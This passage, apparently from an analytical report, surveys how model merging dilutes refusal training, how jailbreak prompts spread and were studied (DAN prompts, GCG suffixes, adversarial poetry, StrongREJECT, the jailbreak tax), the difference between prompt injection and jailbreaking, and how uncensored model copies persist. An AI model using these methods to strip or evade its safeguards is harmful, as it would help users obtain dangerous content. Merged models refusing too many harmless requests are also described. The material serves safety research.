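Each θ is the complete list of one version's weights. The soup is the same size as a single model and takes no more compute to run, whereas running all k models and averaging their answers takes k times as much.

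Averaging models' weights can fail because the same unit may do different things in each model. Suppose one model detects cats with its first unit and dogs with its second, and another model does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two units that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs. Wortsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which averages of image models trained from scratch did no better than guessing. They avoided the problem by starting every version from the same pretrained model, so that the units still matched across versions.

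Even then, a plain average could score below the best single version. The team fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. The best single version scored 80.38%, and the average of all 72 scored 79.97%. The team did better with a "greedy soup", adding versions to the average one at a time, from best to worst, and keeping each only if accuracy on a held-out set of images did not fall. The resulting average of five versions scored 81.03%. The final score came from a separate set of images, so the selection could not inflate it. In tests on language models, which the team called preliminary, the greedy soup scored between 0 and 1.4 percentage points higher than the best single version.

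### Adding and subtracting what a model has learned

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the change that fine-tuning makes. They called this change a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding the task vectors for two skills to the base model, as θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), can give the model both skills. Subtracting a task vector, as θ_base − λτ, can weaken the behavior that the fine-tuning trained. The number λ sets the strength of the change.

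In the main safety test, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, reduced it only to 1.8%. Subtraction raised perplexity on ordinary text slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the experiment shows that subtraction can reduce toxic language but provides little evidence about refusals. Ilharco and colleagues also stated that their method needs models with the same architecture, and that they had only combined vectors from the same starting model.

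A later survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes this kind of subtraction as "surgical removal" of behaviours such as toxic language, without degrading the model's core language ability. Arditi and colleagues used the same metaphor for weight orthogonalization. But language ability did degrade slightly in the GPT-2 experiment, and one result on a 2019 model is not enough to support a general claim about language models.

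Adding several task vectors can cause interference, because one may raise a weight that another lowers. Two methods from 2023 try to reduce it:

- TIES first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes that have that sign. If three models change a weight by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1, a plain average gives +0.2, while TIES gives +0.35.
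- DARE sets each change to zero at random with probability p, and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise. Its expected value is still 0.001, but two sparse vectors collide less often. The method relies on fine-tuning changes being small, typically within 0.002.

Neither method solved the problem of interference. *Resolving Interference (RI)*, by Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, still describes it as making merged models perform worse, and proposes another way to reduce it.

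### Merging to make models safer

Researchers have also used merging to improve alignment. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that trains copies of one model separately for different goals and then averages their weights. With two goals, varying the averaging coefficients λ and 1 − λ gives a range of compromises, and a user can choose among them without training a new model each time.

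Ramé and colleagues applied averaging to reward models in January 2024. A reward model scores answers during preference training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. Averaging several reward models should cancel some of the mistakes they do not share. In a summarisation test, a model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

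Other methods repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, combined task vectors for medicine and finance with one for alignment. Their merged Llama 3 models were substantially safer and lost little or nothing on tests of medical and financial knowledge. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) uses a simpler recipe that needs no safety data. It merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

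θ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after = θ_before + λ(θ_after − θ_before)

With λ = 0.5, the merge keeps half of the change that fine-tuning made. If half is enough to learn the new task but too little to weaken refusals much, the model gets most of the benefit with less damage. This balance appeared on several tasks and models in the study. Merging is therefore a partial remedy for the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues measured, at least for developers who want to keep the refusals.

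### Mergekit and the hobbyist recipes

Hobbyists were averaging image models before they did much merging of language models. Rickard's *Model Merge* describes the practice as fairly common among users of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and gives the example of blending 30% of a photorealistic model with 70% of a cartoon model. Users can easily see from the images what a blend is for and whether it failed. A lost refusal in a language model is much harder to notice, because it appears only when someone makes a request that the model used to decline.

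The most important tool for merging language models was mergekit, written by the software engineer Charles Goddard. It put the published methods behind one interface, so users could combine models by listing them and their proportions. According to Arcee, the AI company that adopted the project, mergekit needs no graphics card, though one with 8 gigabytes of memory can speed it up. Users also didn't need the example data or training decisions that fine-tuning requires.

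MergeKit was popular before it had a paper. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 20 March 2024) described the tool and reported that users had already merged thousands of models with it. Abliteration developed in the opposite order, with the research preceding the tools.

Labonne wrote a popular tutorial here too, in January 2024. *Merge Large Language Models with MergeKit*, a page of reader's notes, quotes it as calling SLERP the most popular merging method at the time. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two sets of weights a and b by moving along an arc between them:

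slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · a + sin(tΩ) · b] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between a and b, and t sets the proportions. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, their plain average has a length of 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. When the angle is small, the formula reduces to (1 − t)a + tb, a plain weighted average. Two fine-tuned versions of one model usually differ very little in direction, so choosing SLERP over averaging may matter less than SLERP's popularity suggests.

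The same notes include an example from the Japanese blogger npaka, who used SLERP to merge Marcoroni-7B-v3 with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1. Judging by its name, the second model was already a merge. After a few rounds of merging, a model can have a dozen or more ancestors, and its maker may not know how all of them were trained.

### Frankenmerges and depth up-scaling

Some hobbyists stacked layers instead of averaging them. They put a block of layers from one model on top of a block from another and called the result, which had more layers than either original, a frankenmerge. The best-known example is Goliath 120B, from November 2023, which interleaved layers from two fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

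Stacking has a weaker justification than averaging. Each layer was trained on the output of the layer before it, but the first layer after a join receives the output of a different layer. Stacking can still work to some extent, because layers add to a shared residual stream and neighbouring layers often make fairly small changes to it. The evidence for model soups doesn't apply to stacking, because it concerns averages of corresponding weights.

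In December 2023, the South Korean company Upstage described a similar operation, which it called "depth up-scaling". The company took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model called SOLAR 10.7B. Performance fell after the join but recovered quickly when Upstage trained the larger model further. Most frankenmerges received no further training after their layers were joined.

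Goliath came out a month before SOLAR, so hobbyists were stacking the layers of large language models before the term "depth up-scaling" appeared in a paper. The hobbyist practice therefore did not begin as a copy of depth up-scaling with the training step left out, though the dates don't show that Upstage got the idea from hobbyists. The idea is older than both models. In 2019, researchers sped up the training of BERT, an earlier language model, by copying and stacking its layers.

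### Merges on the leaderboard

Much of the enthusiasm for merging came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face ranked open-weight models by their scores on public benchmarks. Merged models with 7 billion parameters took many of the top places for their size in late 2023 and early 2024. Researchers competed there too, and the DARE team used its method to make a model that ranked first in that size class.

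People had good reason to doubt the rankings, because a merge could inherit benchmark answers from any ancestor that had trained on the questions, and its maker might never find out. Hugging Face let visitors to the leaderboard hide merged models and models that users had flagged. In June 2024 it replaced the benchmarks with harder ones, citing signs of contamination in newer models as one reason.

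Selection could inflate the scores even without contamination. If someone makes 100 equally good merges, and each one's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.25 points too high on average. Running the same benchmark again doesn't help, because the model will get the same questions that happened to favor it. Wortsman and colleagues avoided this by using one set of images to choose which models to average and another to report accuracy. A hobbyist who picked a merge by its leaderboard score and then cited that score lost this safeguard.

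The mergekit paper's abstract lost a qualifier between preprint and publication. In the preprint, Goddard and colleagues wrote that merging had led to some of the world's most powerful open-source models, "as assessed by the Open LLM Leaderboard". The published abstract makes almost the same claim without that phrase.

None of the leaderboard's benchmarks measured refusals. A merged model could therefore climb the rankings while losing most of its refusal training, and someone who used the rankings to choose models for the next merge would not have noticed the loss.

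### How averaging can weaken refusals

A small example shows how the loss can happen. Let s be the change that refusal training makes to a base model, and m the change that training on mathematics makes to another copy of the same base. Their average is

½(θ_base + s) + ½(θ_base + m) = θ_base + ½s + ½m

The merge keeps half of each change. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score exceeds 5, and that refusal training adds 6 to the score while training on mathematics adds nothing. The merge then adds only 3.

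| Request | Score in the base model | After refusal training | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7: refuses | 4: answers |
| B | 3 | 9: refuses | 6: refuses |

Halving the change in the weights therefore does not halve the number of refusals. The merge may keep or lose nearly all of them, depending on how far the original training pushed the score past the threshold. Real models are more complicated, because the effect of a change in weights is not exactly proportional to its size and m may affect refusals too.

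How much refusal training survives a merge also depends on which models are merged. If both descend from the same safety-trained chat model, both contain the safety-training change s, and their average is θ_base + s + ½(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are their later changes. Refusal training then survives in full unless the later changes interfere with it. If one model never had refusal training, or someone has removed it, averaging dilutes the other model's refusal training. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 avoids this dilution because it adds whole vectors instead of averaging them, but it also adds at full strength any change that weakens refusals.

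### What merging does to refusals

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues published an early warning, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, on 20 June 2024, three months after the mergekit paper. They tested several popular methods and found that merging passed on misalignment as well as expertise. They proposed treating safety as another skill that the merged model has to keep. To do this, they generated safety questions and answers and used them, along with examples of the other desired skills, to choose how much of each model to include.

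Later papers describe the result differently. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), evidently describing the same work, states that merging two aligned models can do so. Avoiding misaligned models might be enough to keep a merge safe under the first description, but under the second, even a merge of two aligned models needs its own safety test.

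*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes close to the toy example, because it merges chat models back towards the base models they came from. Training a model to follow instructions can make its confidence match its accuracy less well, and the merging was meant to correct this. With both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the share of the base model rose, then levelled off at roughly 43–60%, near the base models' own scores. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

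The flat scores are reassuring only about what the model knows, and merging a chat model with its own base adds no new facts about weapons. Refusal training mainly affects whether the model will share what it knows, which the test did not measure. The paper also argues that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is plausible and fits the toxicity scores, but merging doesn't guarantee it, because a merged model can behave differently from both of the models it combines. The merge was less safe than the chat model, which is the relevant comparison for someone replacing the chat model with it.

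Choudhary and colleagues measured refusals directly. They fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B. One learned to refuse harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, and the other learned to grade how harmful a medical request was on a four-level scale. They then merged the two in equal parts with four methods from mergekit. In a second run, they cut the refusal model's training data from about 262,000 examples to 9,000, the same number as the grading model had. These are the shares of jailbreak prompts that each model refused:

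| Model | Refusal training on 262,000 examples | Refusal training on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 1B | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Grading model | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Refusal model | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Merge by averaging | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| Merge by SLERP | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| Merge by TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| Merge by DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% |

In the first run, refusals mostly survived, even though one of the merged models almost never refused. Choudhary and colleagues think the most likely reason is the size of the refusal vector, which was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. TIES is designed to favour large changes. The two task vectors did not oppose each other, since they were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. In the second run, with a smaller refusal vector, every merge refused less, and the version with DARE refused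 about as often as the original Gemma.

The second run can't separate the effect of vector size from that of training quality, because the refusal model trained on less data was also worse at refusing before the merge. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scaling the vectors to equal length as a cleaner test. The grading model is also an unusual one to merge because it was trained to answer with a harm rating, so a response that wasn't counted as a refusal didn't necessarily help with a harmful request. The results come from one very small model and one pair of skills, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a hobbyist's 70-billion-parameter merge would behave.

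In this experiment, SLERP, which the 2024 tutorial called the most popular method, gave nearly identical results to plain averaging because the weights pointed in almost the same direction in every layer. When weights are that closely aligned, mergekit falls back on plain averaging.

The merges also rated medical requests much less accurately than the grading model, which a refusal count would not show. The grading model rated 77.0% correctly, while the merges rated at most 12.9% correctly in the first run. Random guessing among four ratings would give 25%, so the merges probably scored lower because they often refused instead of giving a rating. They also answered only 72.9% to 81.0% of harmless requests, compared with 92.9% for the original Gemma. Merging can therefore make a model refuse too much as well as too little.

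### The caveats that dropped out

The need for a shared starting model survived better than the other caveats, partly because it is hard to violate. Weights can be averaged only if their matrices have the same dimensions, and hobbyists mostly merged models from the same family. 10a Labs found that the uncensored merges most often used Llama or Mistral models. But matching dimensions don't prove that two models share a starting model, because two companies can separately train models with the same architecture. Software that compares only the dimensions would accept the pair.

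The rule about choosing and testing on separate data fared worse, because the leaderboard rewarded people for ignoring it. The original papers never advised testing refusals after a merge, so hobbyists did not drop that caveat. Wortsman and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers, and Ilharco and colleagues' language model had no refusals to lose, so neither team had a reason to mention it. Such tests became necessary when hobbyists applied the methods to chat models, but nobody wrote this down until Hammoud and colleagues did, after thousands of merges were already public.

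People who use weight orthogonalization to reduce refusals normally count the refusals that remain, but someone merging models for better mathematics or livelier fiction has no reason to. Merging's effect on refusals is also harder to predict, since it depends on which models are merged, in what proportions, and how far training moved each one's weights. A merge of an uncensored model with a safety-trained one could refuse about as often as either.

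Someone who downloads an abliterated model knows from the name that its maker tried to remove the refusals. A merge's name may not reveal this. Mergekit writes a model card that lists the source models and settings, which is more than many abliterated models offer, but the list doesn't describe how the merged model behaves. A developer who picks a merge for its benchmark scores and builds a public chatbot on it may want the refusals, and may not discover that they are gone until a user notices.

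## Jailbreak prompts: from user forums to papers and back

Hobbyists got weight orthogonalization and most merging methods from researchers, but many jailbreak prompts spread from users to researchers. Users began sharing these prompts soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and researchers later collected and tested them. The best-known family was called "Do Anything Now". Prompts, test questions and names have since moved in both directions.

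### What users shared in the first year

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. The team classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

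The 131 "jailbreak communities" in the study are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. Jailbreaks were shared by 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one each. A core of 28 accounts averaged nine prompts and kept improving them for more than 100 days. Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, about three quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users could look up prompts by tag.

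Shen and colleagues then tried the prompts on six models, with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. The models complied most often with requests for political lobbying (85.5%), legal opinions (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). Those answers broke the policy, but many would not have helped anyone do serious damage.

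Researchers soon built on what users had written. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing jailbreak prompts by strategy, observed 92 people writing their own, and used the results to build a prototype that generated prompts automatically. Shen and colleagues published their code and an anonymised version of their data, and later researchers took test questions from it.

The old prompts have become much less effective. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which 70.9% of the collected prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested newly assembled prompts on seven small open-weight models. Role-play prompts, the kind forums had made famous, produced at least partly harmful answers 14.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. Most of those successes came from Mistral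 7B, which often complied without any jailbreak.

### An automated attack becomes a standard test

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) introduced GCG, the automated search for adversarial suffixes. The search needs access to a model's weights, but some suffixes found on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues released their code, and other researchers built the attack into HarmBench, the benchmark that Arditi and colleagues used. Open-source security tools such as NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT also added it, so testers didn't have to write their own version.

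A year later, Souly, Lu and colleagues tested two versions of GCG in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Both worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and the team suggested that developers may have trained newer models to resist such suffixes. That is plausible, but anyone with the weights of a newer open-weight model can run a fresh search for suffixes, which might still succeed.

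### How "prompt injection" came to mean jailbreaking

According to *The Economist*, as quoted in Willison (2025), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison "and others independently" coined the term "prompt injection" in the summer of 2022. It is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which a program mixes a stranger's input into its own database commands. In prompt injection, an application combines its developer's instructions with text from an unvetted source, and the language model follows instructions hidden in that text.

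In a prompt injection attack on an assistant that summarises email, a stranger could send the user a message that gets the assistant to forward the user's private documents. Refusal training gives the model no reason to decline, because forwarding a document is an ordinary action. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model's refusals. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison as saying that an attack is not prompt injection if it doesn't join trusted and untrusted text.

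In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Researchers did this too. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among the strategies of jailbreak prompts, and Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admitted he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an online conversation changed his mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier later titled a post about a jailbreak *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*.

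Willison attributes the drift to people adopting the first meaning they guess for a new term. Someone who has never heard of SQL injection will take "prompt injection" to mean putting a bad prompt into a model. With this problem in mind, he chose a later term, "lethal trifecta", for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. But making a term's meaning hard to guess only partly prevents drift. "Abliteration" has no obvious meaning either, and people still extended it to methods that don't use a refusal direction.

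Jailbreaks and prompt injection require different defences. A company can limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting what its assistant may read and do, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it sends anything. Those restrictions won't stop a user from getting dangerous instructions out of the model. Better refusal training might, but it would do little against prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* warns that vendors sell "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks it covers.

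Pillar Security also notes that two widely used security guides, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Grouping them is reasonable, since both work through crafted text and may share a cause. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely heavily on a text's style to identify its source. Mistakes about the source make both kinds of attack possible, and rewriting the text in another style cut the attack success rate from 61% to 10%. If the two share a cause, one remedy might eventually work for both, but for now buyers still need to know which one a product addresses.

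### Testing whether the answers were any use

Souly and colleagues wrote that many papers claimed near-100% success for their jailbreaks, and that exaggeration was perhaps more common than not. One example was a translation-based attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The paper describing it printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly's team tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing a reader could act on.

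They built StrongREJECT to measure useful answers instead. It consists of 313 questions that major models refuse, in six categories, and each has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. A language model then grades each response:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales these ratings to between 0 and 1. A response that complies but gets 2 out of 5 for both qualities therefore scores 0.25, but would count as a full success if only refusals were counted.

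To check the grader, the team had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. The table shows how far, on average, several scoring methods were from the human ratings. A positive number means the method overrated the jailbreaks.

| Scoring method | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Asking a language model whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 |
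| GPT-4 grading, from Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study | +0.21 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT's grader | +0.01 |

This affects how reliable the earlier results on model weights are. Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier, which did well here. Qi and colleagues' grading did worse, but we can't simply subtract 0.21 from their harmfulness rate because it counted only answers with the top grade.

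Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models with the full set of questions. Only six scored above 0.3 on GPT-4o, and most scored well below what their original papers had reported. But when they took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each question, the average score was at least 0.95 on every model. That average somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because picking the highest of 37 imperfect grades favours answers that were graded too high by mistake, and a real attacker would have to recognise the best answer. Still, a persistent user with a long list of published jailbreaks can get through even if most of them are weak.

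The team suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they needed a model that would answer with or without a jailbreak, so they used Dolphin, an uncensored hobbyist fine-tune from Eric Hartford's group. The jailbreaks that made ordinary models most willing to answer tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

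### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT's grader judges whether an answer is convincing, but a convincing answer can be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse biology or mathematics questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were right. For Llama 3.1 models, they produced the refusals with a system prompt or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that the model's safety training made it refuse. As a control, they made equally strange but harmless versions of the same problems.

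They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of school mathematics problems. With the worst jailbreak in the system-prompt test, which had a tax of 91%, the model stopped refusing, but only about 8% of its answers were correct.

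The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied greatly between methods. The highest tax in any experiment was 92%. On Claude it reached 26%, and two of the attacks there got an answer more than 99% of the time. But filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced the Llama models' accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning them not to refuse. The tax was no smaller for larger models, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax.

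The two studies' results seem to conflict on PAIR, an automated method in which one language model writes prompts for another. PAIR was among the most effective jailbreaks on StrongREJECT but caused some of the largest losses of accuracy in tests by Nikolić and colleagues. The difference in tasks may explain this. A loose paraphrase is more likely to ruin a mathematics problem, where changing one number is enough, than a general question. Nikolić's team tried to prevent such changes by instructing the attacking model not to alter the question. StrongREJECT may also have given high scores to answers that were detailed but wrong.

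The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to uncensored models. Nikolić and colleagues did not test weight orthogonalization, but models edited this way have mostly kept their exam scores, with exceptions such as Yi's lower mathematics scores. Changing the weights therefore seems to preserve a model's abilities better than many elaborate prompts do.

Success rates still depend heavily on the scoring method. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports that 29.1% of answers were successes if partly harmful ones counted, and 2.6% if only fully harmful ones did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.4% and 0.4%, while a rule-based check of the same 250 answers gave 40.8%. A headline could therefore give very different impressions of that model depending on which figure it used.

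### The withheld poems

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported that harmful requests often got past refusals when written as verse. Co-author Federico Pierucci told DW (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025) that adversarial suffixes had inspired the work. Those suffixes were first found by mathematical search, but people can write the poems by hand.

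The team tested 20 handwritten poems on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe, with a range from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives no matching result for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% does not measure how much the verse added. A larger experiment does. The team had a language model turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse, and the unsafe share rose from 8.1% to 43.1%:

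| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

That is strong evidence of an effect on many models, but "universal" goes too far. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). The abstract's claim of success rates "up to 18 times higher" matches only Qwen3-Max, which went from 2.9% to 55.4%. The increase across all models was about fivefold, while the introduction gives "up to three times". The three AI judges could mark an answer unsafe merely for engaging with a harmful request, so the study measured the models' willingness to answer more than the usefulness of their answers. People did check a sample of the judgements.

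The researchers did not release the poems, but they gave the companies the full dataset before publication. *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025) reports that they withheld the poems because others could easily replicate them, and that only Anthropic had replied. If the poems are easy to replicate, though, withholding them prevents little. It did deny people a ready-made set that worked better than the machine-written verse, but it also stopped outsiders from checking the 62% figure. Schneier thought the team should release its data.

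News coverage emphasized the secrecy. Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails* repeated the team's comment to *Wired* that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public", and Landymore's article for Futurism had the headline *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. The researchers themselves chose the catchier label. Landymore reported Matteo Prandi's remark that "adversarial riddles" would have been more accurate, but that poetry was "a much better name".

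Some reports merged the two experiments. The 20 poems concerned weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, but Farrant wrote that they included requests for hate speech, sexual content and suicide instructions, and Engadget connected the 62% with suicide and child sexual abuse material. Those subjects came from the 1,200 converted prompts, for which the rates on suicide and child sexual exploitation were both about 37%. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor (*AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content*, 2025) described the outputs as "clear harms to communities and individuals", although they came from laboratory tests.

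Follow-up work supports the basic effect but does not settle its size. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) extends it to stories, but is by the original team. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) analyzed adversarial poems and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient, which fits Prandi's doubts about the name. It also repeats the "eighteen times" figure as applying "across major model providers", without mentioning that only one model came close to it. Neither study independently repeats the original test. That would require the 20 poems and a team with no ties to the lab, which belongs to DexAI, a company that works on ethical AI.

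### Patching a prompt and recalling a file

A company that hosts its model can respond to a new jailbreak by retraining the model or adding filters. OpenAI's update of November 2023 worked against most known prompts at first, but Shen and colleagues found that changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Anthropic has since added classifiers, separate models that check an answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. In June 2026, Willison wondered whether the classifiers had finally dealt with the suffix attacks of 2023, and noted that, according to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Mythos model.

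A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did that month. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers, and that it understood the reason for the order to be a reported jailbreak. Willison lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and by then Anthropic had updated its safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*).

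The word "jailbreak", which started on user forums, became part of a dispute over export controls in which people disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak at all. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal" one. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the government's report, told *The Atlantic* that the model was working as intended, because it had been given ordinary requests to find and fix faults in code. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as wanting "a consistent way to assess and fix" jailbreaks.

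The developer of an open-weight model can't update or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the existing copies keep their old weaknesses, including to old prompts. People who use an edited model chose it because it refuses less, so they don't see that as a fault and have no reason to install an update that would bring the refusals back.

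## How copies outlast the original upload

When a website deletes an altered model, the copies that other people have made of it survive. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 quantized (compressed) copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Redistributors publish these copies under their own accounts.

At least 1,055 accounts produced original models and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the producers did both. Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, while 61% of producers published only one model.

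### The accounts that do the copying

The largest redistributor published 2,905 copies (36%). It runs a partly automated conversion service and takes public requests; these requests had filled about 3,000 discussion threads. The account Triangle104 published 936 copies (11%), choosing models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third account published 364 (4%) while converting more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Its owner claims to belong to the largest redistributor's team, so two operations may account for more than half of the copies.

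The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by huihui-ai, or more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove it from public view.

10a Labs counted repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, so if three accounts convert the same model, that counts as three copies. This is a sensible way to judge how hard a model is to remove, because someone has to find and delete each page separately, but it is a poor guide to how many different models exist.

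The supply of uncensored models also doesn't depend on any one developer's releases. Western developers made the original models in 57% of the repositories, and Chinese developers in 38%. The Chinese share of new uncensored models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. The study attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, since the largest redistributors copy both Western and Chinese models.

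### One model's path to an application

Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral is one of the models that 10a Labs followed from its source to an application:

1. The French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mixtral.
2. Eric Hartford, who creates the Dolphin models, fine-tuned Mixtral to refuse less. Hartford's accounts publish both originals and compressed copies, so here the producer is also a redistributor.
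3. The Ollama registry offered the model, which allowed a program's user to fetch it with one command.
4. A GitHub user built two hacking tools on it. The tools supply instructions and an interface, and the user didn't need to alter the model any further.

Each site stores its own files, so a deletion on one has no effect on the others:

| Removal | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face deletes the producer's upload | New downloads from that page | Other accounts' copies, the registry's copy and both tools |
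| Ollama deletes its copy | New installations that fetch the model from the registry | Copies on Hugging Face and on users' computers |
| GitHub deletes the tools | Downloads of that code from GitHub | The model and any copies of the code |

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce availability, and gives the Hugging Face account Triangle104 as an example. The account's profile and models disappeared from the site after the team had collected its data. According to the study, the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but those copies were its own uploads and disappeared with it. Other redistributors had probably converted many of the same originals, and people who had downloaded the files still have them. 10a Labs doesn't report searching for each of the 936 models by name, which would show how many are still public.

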